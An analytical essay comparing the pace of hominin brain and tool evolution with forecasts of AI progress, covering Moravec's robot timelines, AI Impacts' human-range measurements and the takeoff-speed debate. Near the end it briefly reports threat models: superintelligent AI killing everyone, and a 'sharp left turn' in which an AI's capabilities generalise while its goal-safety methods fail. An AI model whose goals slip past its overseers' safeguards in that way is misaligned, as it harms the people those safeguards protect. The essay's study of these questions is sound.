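Gingerich looked for such periods within the last 3.2 million years. He merged the 14 series into a single series of 233 skulls and grouped the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, roughly the margin of error in their dates. He tested every stretch of at least five bins to see whether brain size had stayed about the same, changed at random or moved in one direction. Brains stayed about the same size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, then grew until 1.5 million years ago. They changed little from then until 700,000 years ago, then grew again almost until farming began.

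The boundaries between the phases are uncertain, and the last phase of growth could have begun at any time between 1.1 million and 400,000 years ago. Gingerich found four phases with bins of both 50,000 and 200,000 years, but the kind of change he found in them depended on the bin size. With 50,000-year bins, he could not distinguish the two phases of growth from random change. With 200,000-year bins, the growth was clear, but the two quiet phases looked random.

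Growth in steps can still be very slow. The phase that began two million years ago lasted about 20,000 generations. If brains grew from the 609 ml of *Homo habilis* to the 825 ml of *Homo ergaster* during that phase, they gained an average of 0.0015 percent per generation. Evolution can go much faster. Gingerich estimated how much brain size changed from one generation to the next. Even at his lowest estimate that allows for changes of direction, brains would have grown from 446 to 1,499 ml in about 100,000 years if every change had been an increase.

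Whether this phase was a discontinuity depends on the trend used for comparison. At the whole-span rate of 0.21, growth from 609 to 825 ml would have taken 1.5 million years, so the phase was three times as fast as that trend. But brains had hardly grown in the million years before the phase, and at that pace the same growth would have taken far longer.

Tattersall and colleagues see even less regularity. They compare published braincase volumes species by species, without a statistical test, and find that most increases came with new species. In East Africa, two skulls from about 1.6 million years ago held 848 and 804 ml. One from about a million years ago held 995 ml, but another from about 900,000 years ago held only 700 to 800 ml. If all the East African skulls of this period belong to one species, its brain did not grow consistently over 800,000 years. Java may be an exception. Average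 volume there rose from 917 ml more than a million years ago to 1,148 ml about 110,000 years ago.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024). They assembled 285 skulls and split the age of each into the average age of its species and the skull's difference from that average. This let them test separately whether later species had larger brains and whether later members of the same species did. They also allowed for body weight and how closely the species were related. Because the family tree, the dates and some of the species labels are uncertain, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 possible trees and 1,000 versions of the data.

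Brain size increased over time within species, faster in more recent species and fastest in Neanderthals. Once the analysis accounted for body weight, later species did not have significantly larger brains simply because they were later. Püschel and colleagues take this as evidence against punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change in short bursts separated by long periods of stability.

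Their result held up in 24 versions of the model, but it has weak points. For the 184 of 285 skulls without a body weight, Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from the estimates for the same species, sometimes also matching period and region. Some of the acceleration may also come from measuring over shorter intervals, since the recent species in their data tend to span less time than *Homo erectus* does.

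The two papers also measure different things. Tattersall and colleagues use absolute brain size, so they count a new species with a larger body and a proportionally larger brain as a step up, while Püschel and colleagues do not. It is also hard to decide where one species ends and the next begins. If brain size increases steadily in a lineage and someone gives the later, larger-brained members a new species name, the same increase is counted as a difference between species instead of growth within one.

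*Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) first compares the average brain size of all hominins between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago with six patterns, including steady growth, random change and long stability with a sudden shift. Steady growth fitted best by far. But the average can also rise when a small-brained species dies out, even if no species' brain grows. *Paranthropus boisei*, with a 508 ml brain, shared East Africa with *Homo ergaster*, which had an 825 ml brain. The average of the two is about 667 ml, and it would have risen by 24 percent when *Paranthropus boisei* died out.

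Du and colleagues therefore divided the rise into growth within lineages, the appearance of new lineages and the extinction of old ones. Growth within lineages accounted for 88 percent of the rise when they sorted the fossils into few species and 64 percent when they used more. New lineages and extinctions mattered most between about two million and one million years ago, when larger-brained *Homo* appeared and smaller-brained hominins disappeared.

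Du and colleagues then asked whether growth within lineages was really steady. Using typical figures for the strength of natural selection and for how readily human brain size responds to it, they calculated that constant selection should enlarge the brain by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years. The fossils show slower growth in every period but one. Constant selection could produce such slow growth only if it were so weak that field studies could hardly detect it. They think it more likely that short bursts of growth alternated with stability or random change, too quickly for the fossils to show. Brain growth may therefore look gradual over a million years even though it was abrupt over periods of a thousand years.

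These studies do not settle whether brains grew mainly within species or when new species appeared, but none of them finds a single jump from an ape-sized brain to a human-sized one.

### Tools, fire and cumulative culture

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old. Their makers probably had brains of about 450 ml, a tenth larger than a chimpanzee's. Tattersall and colleagues consider stone toolmaking perhaps the most important mental innovation in human evolution, yet brains did not grow noticeably in the species that began it. The oldest known tools are unlikely to be the first ever made. Key used the dates of known sites to estimate that toolmaking began about 3.9 million years ago.

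Hand-axes, shaped on both sides, appeared about 1.76 million years ago. Possible signs of fire use date from 1.5 to 1.0 million years ago, and definite signs appear by 780,000 years ago. Wooden spears, digging sticks and structures were in use by 400,000 years ago.

A group can hand down a skill for a long time without improving it. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no break in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. But the tools stayed simple for over a million years. Culture becomes cumulative when each generation adds to what it has learned, until people can do things that none of them could have invented alone.

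Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date this change by counting the steps needed to make a tool. They studied 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*. For comparison, they counted the steps in tools that needed no cumulative culture: those made by chimpanzees and other primates, by people who had never worked stone, and by random flaking. The table combines the counts in ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

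| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Made without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. Neanderthals made tools that took 9 to 13 steps.

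This is better evidence that cumulative culture existed by then than that it began then. A tool that takes 15 steps to make is hard to explain without cumulative culture, but people who have it can also make simple tools. Anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures may have come earlier and rotted away. The sharpness of the rise is also uncertain. The sample includes tools from Greenland, Oceania and the Americas, which people reached only late in prehistory, and a more varied collection is likely to contain more extreme examples.

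*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (2022) reaches a similar date from a different kind of evidence. It places the earliest signs of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, based on experiments in which modern people tried to learn ancient techniques. The participants found it very hard to learn to make late hand-axes, or tools with stone heads fixed to wooden handles, by watching alone.

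### A transition without a single date

If larger brains had directly produced better technology, brain size and technology should have risen together. The table lists some major technological changes alongside the brain sizes of the time and Gingerich's phases.

| Change | Years ago | Typical brain | Trend in brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known stone tools | 3.3 million | 450 ml | Flat |
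| Hand-axes | 1.76 million | 825 ml | Growing |
| Certain use of fire | 780,000 | 960 ml | Flat |
| Tools beyond what one person could invent | 600,000 | 1,230 ml | Growing |
| Farming | 12,000 | 1,330–1,500 ml | Beginning to shrink |
| Modern science | 400 | 1,330 ml | Smaller than in the late Paleolithic |

Stone tools appeared more than a million years before the first phase of brain growth. Hand-axes appeared during that phase but then changed little for a long time. Brain growth and technological change match best around 600,000 years ago, when *Homo heidelbergensis* had a much larger brain than earlier species and toolmaking became more complex, but the dates are too rough to show which came first. Key argues that each may have driven the other, because better tools brought in the food that a large brain needs, and larger brains made better tools possible. Farming and science do not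 fit the pattern, since they appeared after brains had stopped growing.

Language might have been the decisive change, but it left no fossils, and proposed dates for it differ by more than a million years. Key suggests that hominins may have needed it to teach each other to make hand-axes, which would put it about 1.8 million years ago. Tattersall and colleagues think that *Homo sapiens* invented it suddenly, around 100,000 years ago. They also think that brains then shrank because thinking in symbols required less brain tissue than earlier ways of thinking. That explanation is speculative, but if they are right about the date, what may be the most important change in human thinking was abrupt and did not involve a larger brain.

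The time from apes to humans therefore depends on which change counts as the start. Scott Alexander's conversion gave 11 months of AI progress for a last step of seven million years. The same formula gives about five months if the step began with stone tools, 29 days if it began 600,000 years ago, and 14 hours if it began with farming. But hominins were already more capable at the later starting points. Those of 600,000 years ago had fire, hand-axes and brains three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the 29 days cannot be the time from chimpanzee level to human level.

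## AI between animal ability and the best human ability

Converting evolutionary time into AI time assumes that an AI system can be at chimpanzee level and, later, at human level. Forecasters have often placed AI on a scale like this, with animals at the lower levels, ordinary people above them and Einstein near the top. The scale is useful only if AI systems move through the levels in order and if we can estimate how far apart the levels are.

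### Moravec's schedule for robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to repeat the stages of animal evolution. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes four generations of general-purpose robots and illustrates them with a robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef. A reptile-like robot would follow its program and keep banging its elbow. A mammal-like robot would gradually learn to use its other hand, and a monkey-like robot would discover the problem in a simulation before it started to cook. The fourth generation would also reason like a person.

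Moravec revised the dates and the computing power in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) and again in *Robots, After All* (2003). The table gives power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). One instruction is about as much work as adding two ten-digit numbers.

| Robot comparable to | Date given in 1991 | Date given in 1999 | Date given in 2003 | MIPS, 1999 estimate | MIPS, 2003 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
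| Lizard or other reptile | 2000–2010 | 2010 | 2020 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Mouse or other small mammal | 2010–2020 | – | about 2033 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | – | about 2043 | 5 million | 10 million |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 2040 | about 2053 | 100 million | 300 million |

The estimates of computing power start from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement in about a million small regions, ten times a second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's image-processing circuitry, which gives 75 million MIPS for the whole brain, and he rounded this up to 100 million. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled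 that in the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of their volume and got an estimate a tenth as large.

Moravec's hardware forecast turned out well. *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s, and by 2022 a $1,600 video game graphics card could perform about 80 trillion operations per second, or 80 million MIPS. The robots came much more slowly. People could buy robot vacuum cleaners in 2010, but they could not buy the person-sized machine that would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, either then or in 2020. By 2020, however, GPT-3 could write passable essays, an ability that belongs on the top rung.

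Moravec noted this mismatch in 1991. Computers already played chess at grandmaster level, he wrote, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for picking up the pieces. His explanation was that animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are not very good at it. He expected reasoning programs to develop separately and be combined with robots at the end. His ladder therefore measures perception and movement, and a machine's place on it is a poor guide to how well the machine can reason.

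Moravec also said it would count against his view if robots still lacked some animal or human skills once their computers could match a whole brain. The early 2020s seem to fit that description, but this doesn't clearly refute him. He thought commercial robots tended to use techniques about ten years after laboratories first demonstrated them, and software takes time to catch up with hardware.

### Ten million times as fast as evolution

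Moravec also used the ladder to compare the pace of computing with that of animal evolution. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) compares the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems with the bits of memory in common large computers. Worms had a few hundred neurons 570 million years ago, and the computers of 1940 had a few hundred bits. Apes had 20 billion neurons about 30 million years ago, and some home computers of 2000 had tens of billions of bits. Computers covered in 60 years what had taken animals 540 million, which is nine million times as fast, a figure Moravec rounded to ten million. At that rate, the seven million years of hominin evolution correspond to about eight months.

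This calculation uses something measurable, unlike a simple proportion between two histories. But Moravec acknowledged that matching one bit with one neuron is arbitrary. By that match, ordinary computers would have equalled the 100 billion neurons he attributed to the human brain by about 2005, about 35 years before he predicted human-level robots. In the same essay, Moravec also compares robots with animals by their behaviour, but these matches look forced. He pairs Shakey, a robot of about 1970 that identified large blocks and reasoned about them, with the first animals that had nervous systems, none of which could have done anything like this.

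In 2003 Moravec suggested another method, which treats evolutionary time as a rough guide to engineering difficulty. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots made the same progress in about 20 years. At that rate, the remaining 350 million years of evolution should take robots 35 years, which gives 2038. The same article allows 50 years for human-like robots.

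### Yudkowsky's picture

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) uses a different scale. It places the "village idiot" and Einstein almost together near the left end of a long line of intelligence, with the mouse and the chimpanzee a little further left. The right end is for things like a computer the size of a planet. In everyday life, the village idiot and Einstein seem to be at opposite ends of the scale, but Yudkowsky argues that all human brains have the same parts and differ by perhaps a few minor genetic changes, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from any of them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be much further to the right.

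The 2008 essay is about brain design and how much room there is above humans, and does not estimate how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky comes closer to a forecast in a line quoted in the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He warns that AI might make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence purely as the result of anthropomorphism", because people mistake the village idiot and Einstein for the ends of the scale when they are neighbouring points on it. Slate Star Codex illustrates this reading with dates. An AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

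Those dates also depend on the assumption that the time it takes to improve an AI is proportional to the difference between two brain designs, but a small change in design can be very hard to find. The room for improvement above human ability could be enormous even if AI took fifty years to cross the human range.

The diagram also has no units. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), Scott Alexander explained takeoff with an invented scale on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, average people 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, the human range spans 140 points and the gap between rats and the village idiot spans 50, the reverse of Yudkowsky's diagram.

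### How long machines took to cross the human range

Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts looked into how long AI took to cross the range of human ability in different tasks. For each task, they dated the first program that matched a human beginner and the first that matched or beat the best people.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years to cross | Years from first attempt to beginner |
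|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of 800, 1957 | Rating above any person's, 2006 | about 49 | about 0 |
| Draughts | Probably beats novices, about 1956 | Draws with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 | under 10 |
| Go | Above the lowest rank, before 1987 | Beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 | under 19 |
| Recognising images | 81% correct, 2012 | 95% correct, 2015 | 3 | over 14 |

Chess has the best scale, because Elo ratings turn the difference between two players into an expected result. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76 percent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) treats the human range as crossed when the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any person had achieved by 2020, which was 2,882. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would give an earlier end, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating.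 The start is less certain, because the rating of 800 used for it comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source. Taking these ratings at face value, programs improved at a similar pace before and after passing the best human player, gaining about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year from then until 2020.

The dates for the other games are rougher. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia articles that contradict each other in places. Its end point is a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, the world champion, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were already better than beginners in 1987, so crossing the human range took at least thirty years. AI Impacts (2020)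 estimates that programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level in StarCraft, a computer strategy game.

For image recognition, AI Impacts had to measure beginner performance itself. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), five people tried to name what was in each picture, with five guesses per picture, and scored between 74 and 89 percent. The top of the human range is set by one person who had practised and had an error rate of 5.1 percent. AI took up to five years to cross this range if the weakest of the five counts as the beginner, and less than three if the strongest does. Nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of training, so the full crossing may have taken longer.

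In all three board games, machines spent much longer inside the human range than below it. In image recognition, they spent over 14 years below it and three inside it. Yudkowsky's picture therefore fits image recognition, which many animals can do in some form, better than it fits games that only people play. A commenter in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an online discussion, expected this pattern, with people differing more in activities like programming than in ones like finding a way through a maze. But a single task is weak evidence for the pattern, and more examples are hard to find. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an attempt to extend the list, found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so there is no date for when those programs reached the lower end of the human range.

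### Why the crossing took decades

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw an earlier version of these measurements. In a 2017 essay for Slate Star Codex, he considers four ways to reconcile the argument with the measurements.

Harmful mutations could explain why people with nearly identical brains perform so differently. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares a harmful mutation to breaking a random part of a machine. The damage makes the machine worse, but it does not show that the machine was easy to design or that another random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain may have almost the same structure as a healthy one, yet an AI as capable as the first would not be close to matching the second. This is a good argument against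 inferring from the similarity of human brains that AI will cross the human range quickly. It does not explain why the crossing is slow, because, as Alexander objects, the gap between a mouse and an average person could still be far wider than the gap between that person and Einstein.

Alexander next suggests that evolution shaped human brains for other work, so people play chess very inefficiently. He imagines a girl whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it performs only a few operations per second however fast the computer is. Similarly, a weak chess player may use a tiny part of the brain's capacity and a master much more, which would make the range of human ability wide. Machines could still cross a wide range quickly. Moravec estimated that people with a rare gift for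 mental arithmetic calculate about 100 times as fast as the average person, and a computer becomes 100 times as fast in fewer than seven doublings of speed.

Alexander saw self-driving cars as evidence against this explanation. Driving depends on recognising objects and moving around them, which brains do well, yet in 2017 the cars seemed stuck somewhere between the worst drivers and the best. They had been in development since at least 1995, when, according to Moravec, an experimental vehicle drove itself for more than 95 percent of a journey across the United States. Image recognition also suits the brain, but AI crossed the range of human ability there in three years. Progress in driving may have been slower because a good driver has to cope with rare and strange situations, while an image recognition contest mostly rewards success on ordinary ones.

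The third explanation is that a single task combines many skills, and machines master them at different times. A self-driving car may react faster than any person and never get lost, but fail to cope with ice. Suppose a task needs ten skills, and engineers start on a new one every four years and take two years to bring it from beginner level to the best human level. They will need 38 years to match the best people in all ten, even though each skill took only two. Chess seems to have followed this pattern. For some years after Deep Blue, a person and a computer together could beat either one alone, but The Algorithmic Bridge reports that chess programs eventually became so strong that even grandmasters hindered them.

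Alexander accepted that skills are uneven but found it surprising that they so often average out within the human range. One of his readers replied that people compare themselves with computers only at tasks where either could win. Nobody holds contests between people and computers in compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. This selection effect would make machines seem to stay at human level more than they do.

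The remaining possibility is that the range of human ability really is wide. Alexander illustrates this with a scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, average people 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that took five years to reach 20 and kept gaining points at the same rate would need another 45 years to reach 200. He offers brain size as weak support. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread of 450 is not much smaller than the difference of 550 between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee's, at 500.

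Experiments that count the trials needed to learn a task offer a more direct comparison. In a 1960s study cited in the discussion of the human cognitive spectrum, subjects learned to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The difference between monkeys and children (710 trials) is slightly larger than the difference between children and the best humans (622). But monkeys needed only about 1.9 times as many trials as the children, while the children needed about 5.5 times as many as the best humans. Some of the gap between the children and the best humans reflects age and schooling.

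Other evidence in the same discussion suggests that people differ less in ability than they seem to. The psychologist David Wechsler reported in 1935 that, on measures with real units, the best person in a thousand often scores only two or three times as high as the worst. The much larger gaps in chess or mathematics could come mainly from training, just as most people a thousand years ago could not write because they had not been taught.

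Training and uneven skills together explain the measurements better than mutations do. A chess program that goes from beginner to champion has to make up for what a champion has learned from years of practice and from centuries of other people's games. Even if the inborn difference between a beginner and a champion is as small as Yudkowsky thought, the program would still take a long time to get from one level to the other.

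### Above the best people and below ordinary standards

In an online exchange in 2025, Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, but he stood by his claim about how much room there is for intelligence above the human level.

Others in the discussion doubted that there was a single crossing whose duration could be measured. One pointed out that language models were still well below the village idiot in many important ways and had already passed Einstein in others. This participant added that the curve would still be close to vertical even if the crossing took another ten years and two major theoretical breakthroughs. That is true on a timescale of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, but ten years is long enough for governments to pass several laws. Another participant defended part of the 2008 picture, arguing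 that the best models of 2025 and much weaker ones had similar designs and training, as two human brains do.

By November 2026 the unevenness had become extreme. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

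Three days before the proof appeared, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

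The contrast between the two results is imperfect, because an expert guided the proof, and Epoch's staff are skilled researchers, so a model that falls short of them may still do better than most people. But a mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis would rank among the greatest in history, and nobody would expect such a person to fall short on every task at a research group. One possible reason is that a computer can immediately check whether a proof is correct, which lets a model try repeatedly, while only a person with good judgment can tell whether a report makes the right point.

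### What a level would have to specify

"Mouse level" is a poor name for a stage of AI. It can be defined as an amount of computing power, but Moravec's estimate of that amount tripled between 1999 and 2003. If it instead means a set of abilities, no machine fits it, because chess programs beat grandmasters before any robot could move through a field as well as a mouse.

"Human level" can be precise if it comes with a task, a group of people and the conditions of the test. In chess, for example, a rating above every human player's is a clear milestone. Without those details, "human level" could describe chess programs at any point over 49 years, from the first that could match a beginner to the first with a higher rating than any person. For AI in general, even a range of dates is hard to give, because the range depends on which abilities count and how much weight each gets.

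Alexander's conversion needs two such dates, one for chimpanzee level and one for human level. Nobody can look up either date, even in retrospect, so no record of AI progress could confirm or refute the estimate of 11 months. A forecast that chess programs would improve from a rating of 800 to 2,900 in 11 months would have been easy to check, and it would have been 48 years too short.

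## Whether the rise of humans implies a sudden rise of AI

Even if nobody can date chimpanzee-level AI, the rise of humans might still support a looser forecast, that AI will improve suddenly at some point. The argument has four steps:

1. Ape and human brains differ only modestly.
2. The achievements of apes and humans differ enormously.
3. So a small change in a mind can produce a huge change in power.
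4. So AI may make a similar jump.

Critics mostly accept the first two steps and dispute what follows from them. AI Impacts considers the argument weak but says further research could make it compelling, for example by showing that individual humans are radically superior to apes on some measure that evolution was plausibly improving.

### A threshold on a smooth curve

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, gave a new version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to their book on superintelligent AI. They accept that our ancestors' brains grew gradually. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no special engineering module that explains how they reached the Moon. Our wiring differs somewhat and our prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main anatomical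 difference is that human brains are three or four times as large. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that slow growth carried our ancestors across a threshold, after which slightly more of the same kind of brain made an enormous difference.

They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, an example Yudkowsky had already used for self-improving AI. Adding uranium smoothly raises the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Once k passes one, the reaction runs away, even though the neutrons themselves haven't changed.

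A threshold of this kind gives some warning to anyone who measures the right quantity. Below it, one neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself, or 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The total climbs steeply before the reaction runs away, and a physicist who knows k knows how close the threshold is. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that nobody knows the equivalent of k for AI, because nobody knows which change in human brains mattered. It could have been communication, abstract concepts, a mixture of many abilities that all had to be good enough, or something nobody has thought of. A model three or four times as large as today's might therefore be enough, or AI might need a new design and another decade of research.

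AI models have already grown by far more than fourfold. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or just over five successive fourfold increases. The models became much more useful, but no single increase put one of them as far ahead of the others as humans are ahead of chimpanzees. This shows that a fourfold increase is not usually enough to produce such a lead. It is only weak evidence against a threshold, however, because models approaching a threshold could also go through a series of unremarkable increases.

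Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect AI to repeat the human sequence. Language and science may have been thresholds for people, but AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. The missing piece for AI might be long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, or the ability to build better AI. They say their main claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on thresholds. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one leaves less time to react. They point out that hominins took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to travel the rest of the way.

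### What natural selection favoured

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepts that human abilities rose abruptly but gives an explanation that would not apply to AI. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Natural selection therefore did little to improve these abilities, and simple changes to chimpanzees might have improved them greatly. When circumstances changed and the abilities became useful, they could improve fast.

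Natural selection was also slow to favour these abilities because it does not select for skills that will only help distant descendants. And it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to improve fairly smoothly, though abilities that nobody is working on may still improve suddenly.

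Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but has no sales department. When the company opens one, it goes from selling almost nothing to selling millions of units overnight. Such a jump is possible only because its managers overlooked an obvious way to make money for years, and AI companies are unlikely to be so careless.

AI Impacts similarly argues that natural selection favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term. By that standard of success, it is unclear whether humans are further ahead of earlier hominins than those hominins were ahead of other animals. AI Impacts thinks that consistent selection for human-like success could have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

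Christiano adds that the human case is only limited evidence for jumps, because his own explanation of it might be right. Suppose intelligence improves smoothly when selected for, and changing selection had a probability p of producing a leap like the human one anyway. If intelligence is instead naturally prone to jumps, the probability of the leap was at most 1, so observing it can multiply the odds in favour of jumps by no more than 1/p. Someone who began with a 25 percent belief in jumps should end no higher than 40 percent if p is one half, or 77 percent if p is one tenth. The strength of Christiano's reply therefore depends on how plausible his explanation is. He is not certain that it settles the matter, and according to Astral Codex Ten he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

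### Generality and overlooked improvements

In Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are poor at useful work because they lack generality, regardless of what natural selection favoured. Hominins evolved brains for chipping hand-axes, making water pouches and outwitting one another. Much the same brains later handled nuclear physics and metallurgy, though natural selection had never favoured skill at either. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a design can bring ability in many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

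Yudkowsky also calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano points out that evolution and AI research differ, then returns to smooth progress as the default without working out what curve the difference implies. Yudkowsky concedes that generality should follow a somewhat different curve if people aim for it directly, and in 2021 he thought this was already happening. GPT-3 and MuZero, a program that learned to play many games, handled a wide range of problems in a shallow way, but he considered neither as deeply general as a chimpanzee.

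Much of the disagreement is about how much impact nearly finished inventions have. Christiano thinks that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would already transform the world. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the human impact on the environment. He adds that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His third example is the first nuclear pile, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical but had little practical effect at that point. These examples show that a nearly finished invention can be almost useless, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose famous cases in which it did.

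In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems. If both must be true for the reply to be right, and the two are independent, its chance of being right is only 15 percent. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he considered the numbers very rough and the argument a small part of the evidence.

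His doubts about the first half come from asking why other animals have so little culture. He considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate |
|---|---|
| It is not very useful without human-level general and social skills | 40% |
| Natural selection did not favour it directly | 45% |
| It is too complex to evolve without those skills | 15% |

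Only the second fits Christiano's account well. It has some support, because language needs both a speaker and a listener, and listeners have to trust what they hear. But Ngo notes that many altruistic behaviours overcame similar obstacles, for example by starting among relatives.

He thinks the other two explanations favour a fast takeoff, because one set of skills could suddenly make another valuable or easy to acquire. For example, if learners copy a skill correctly 95 percent of the time instead of 90, it can be passed on about 20 times before it is lost, instead of 10. But copying could take many generations to improve that much, and the number of times a skill could be passed on would rise gradually over that period.

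Ngo objects to the second half because AI developers may also miss simple, powerful changes. Researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book criticizing early versions of them. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees. A late discovery might also cause a larger jump than an early one, because developers would apply it with much more computing power. He adds that developers may not be selecting directly for usefulness, but may instead train AI on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that its skills carry over to other work, as happened with GPT-3.

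That last point is a real difficulty for Christiano, since GPT-3 was trained to predict text and many of its useful abilities were side effects. But companies still choose which models to build on and sell by how useful they are, so they will soon notice a useful side effect. Ngo himself mentions another reason to expect usefulness to rise gradually. An animal has to do everything for itself, but people can make up for the skills that an AI lacks, so an AI can be valuable while it is still bad at parts of a job.

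### Culture and the loss of learning at death

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human leap differently. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods for keeping its goals safe stop working. Supporters of the idea often cite human evolution as evidence. Pope's essay won the $50,000 first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

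Pope argues that nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Natural selection takes one step in that time. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge would grow about 100,000 times as fast as genes could change. Human abilities therefore rose sharply once people could pass on what they had learned, although individual brains had been improving smoothly. The figure of 100,000 is only a rough illustration, because it treats one brain update as equal to one step of natural selection.

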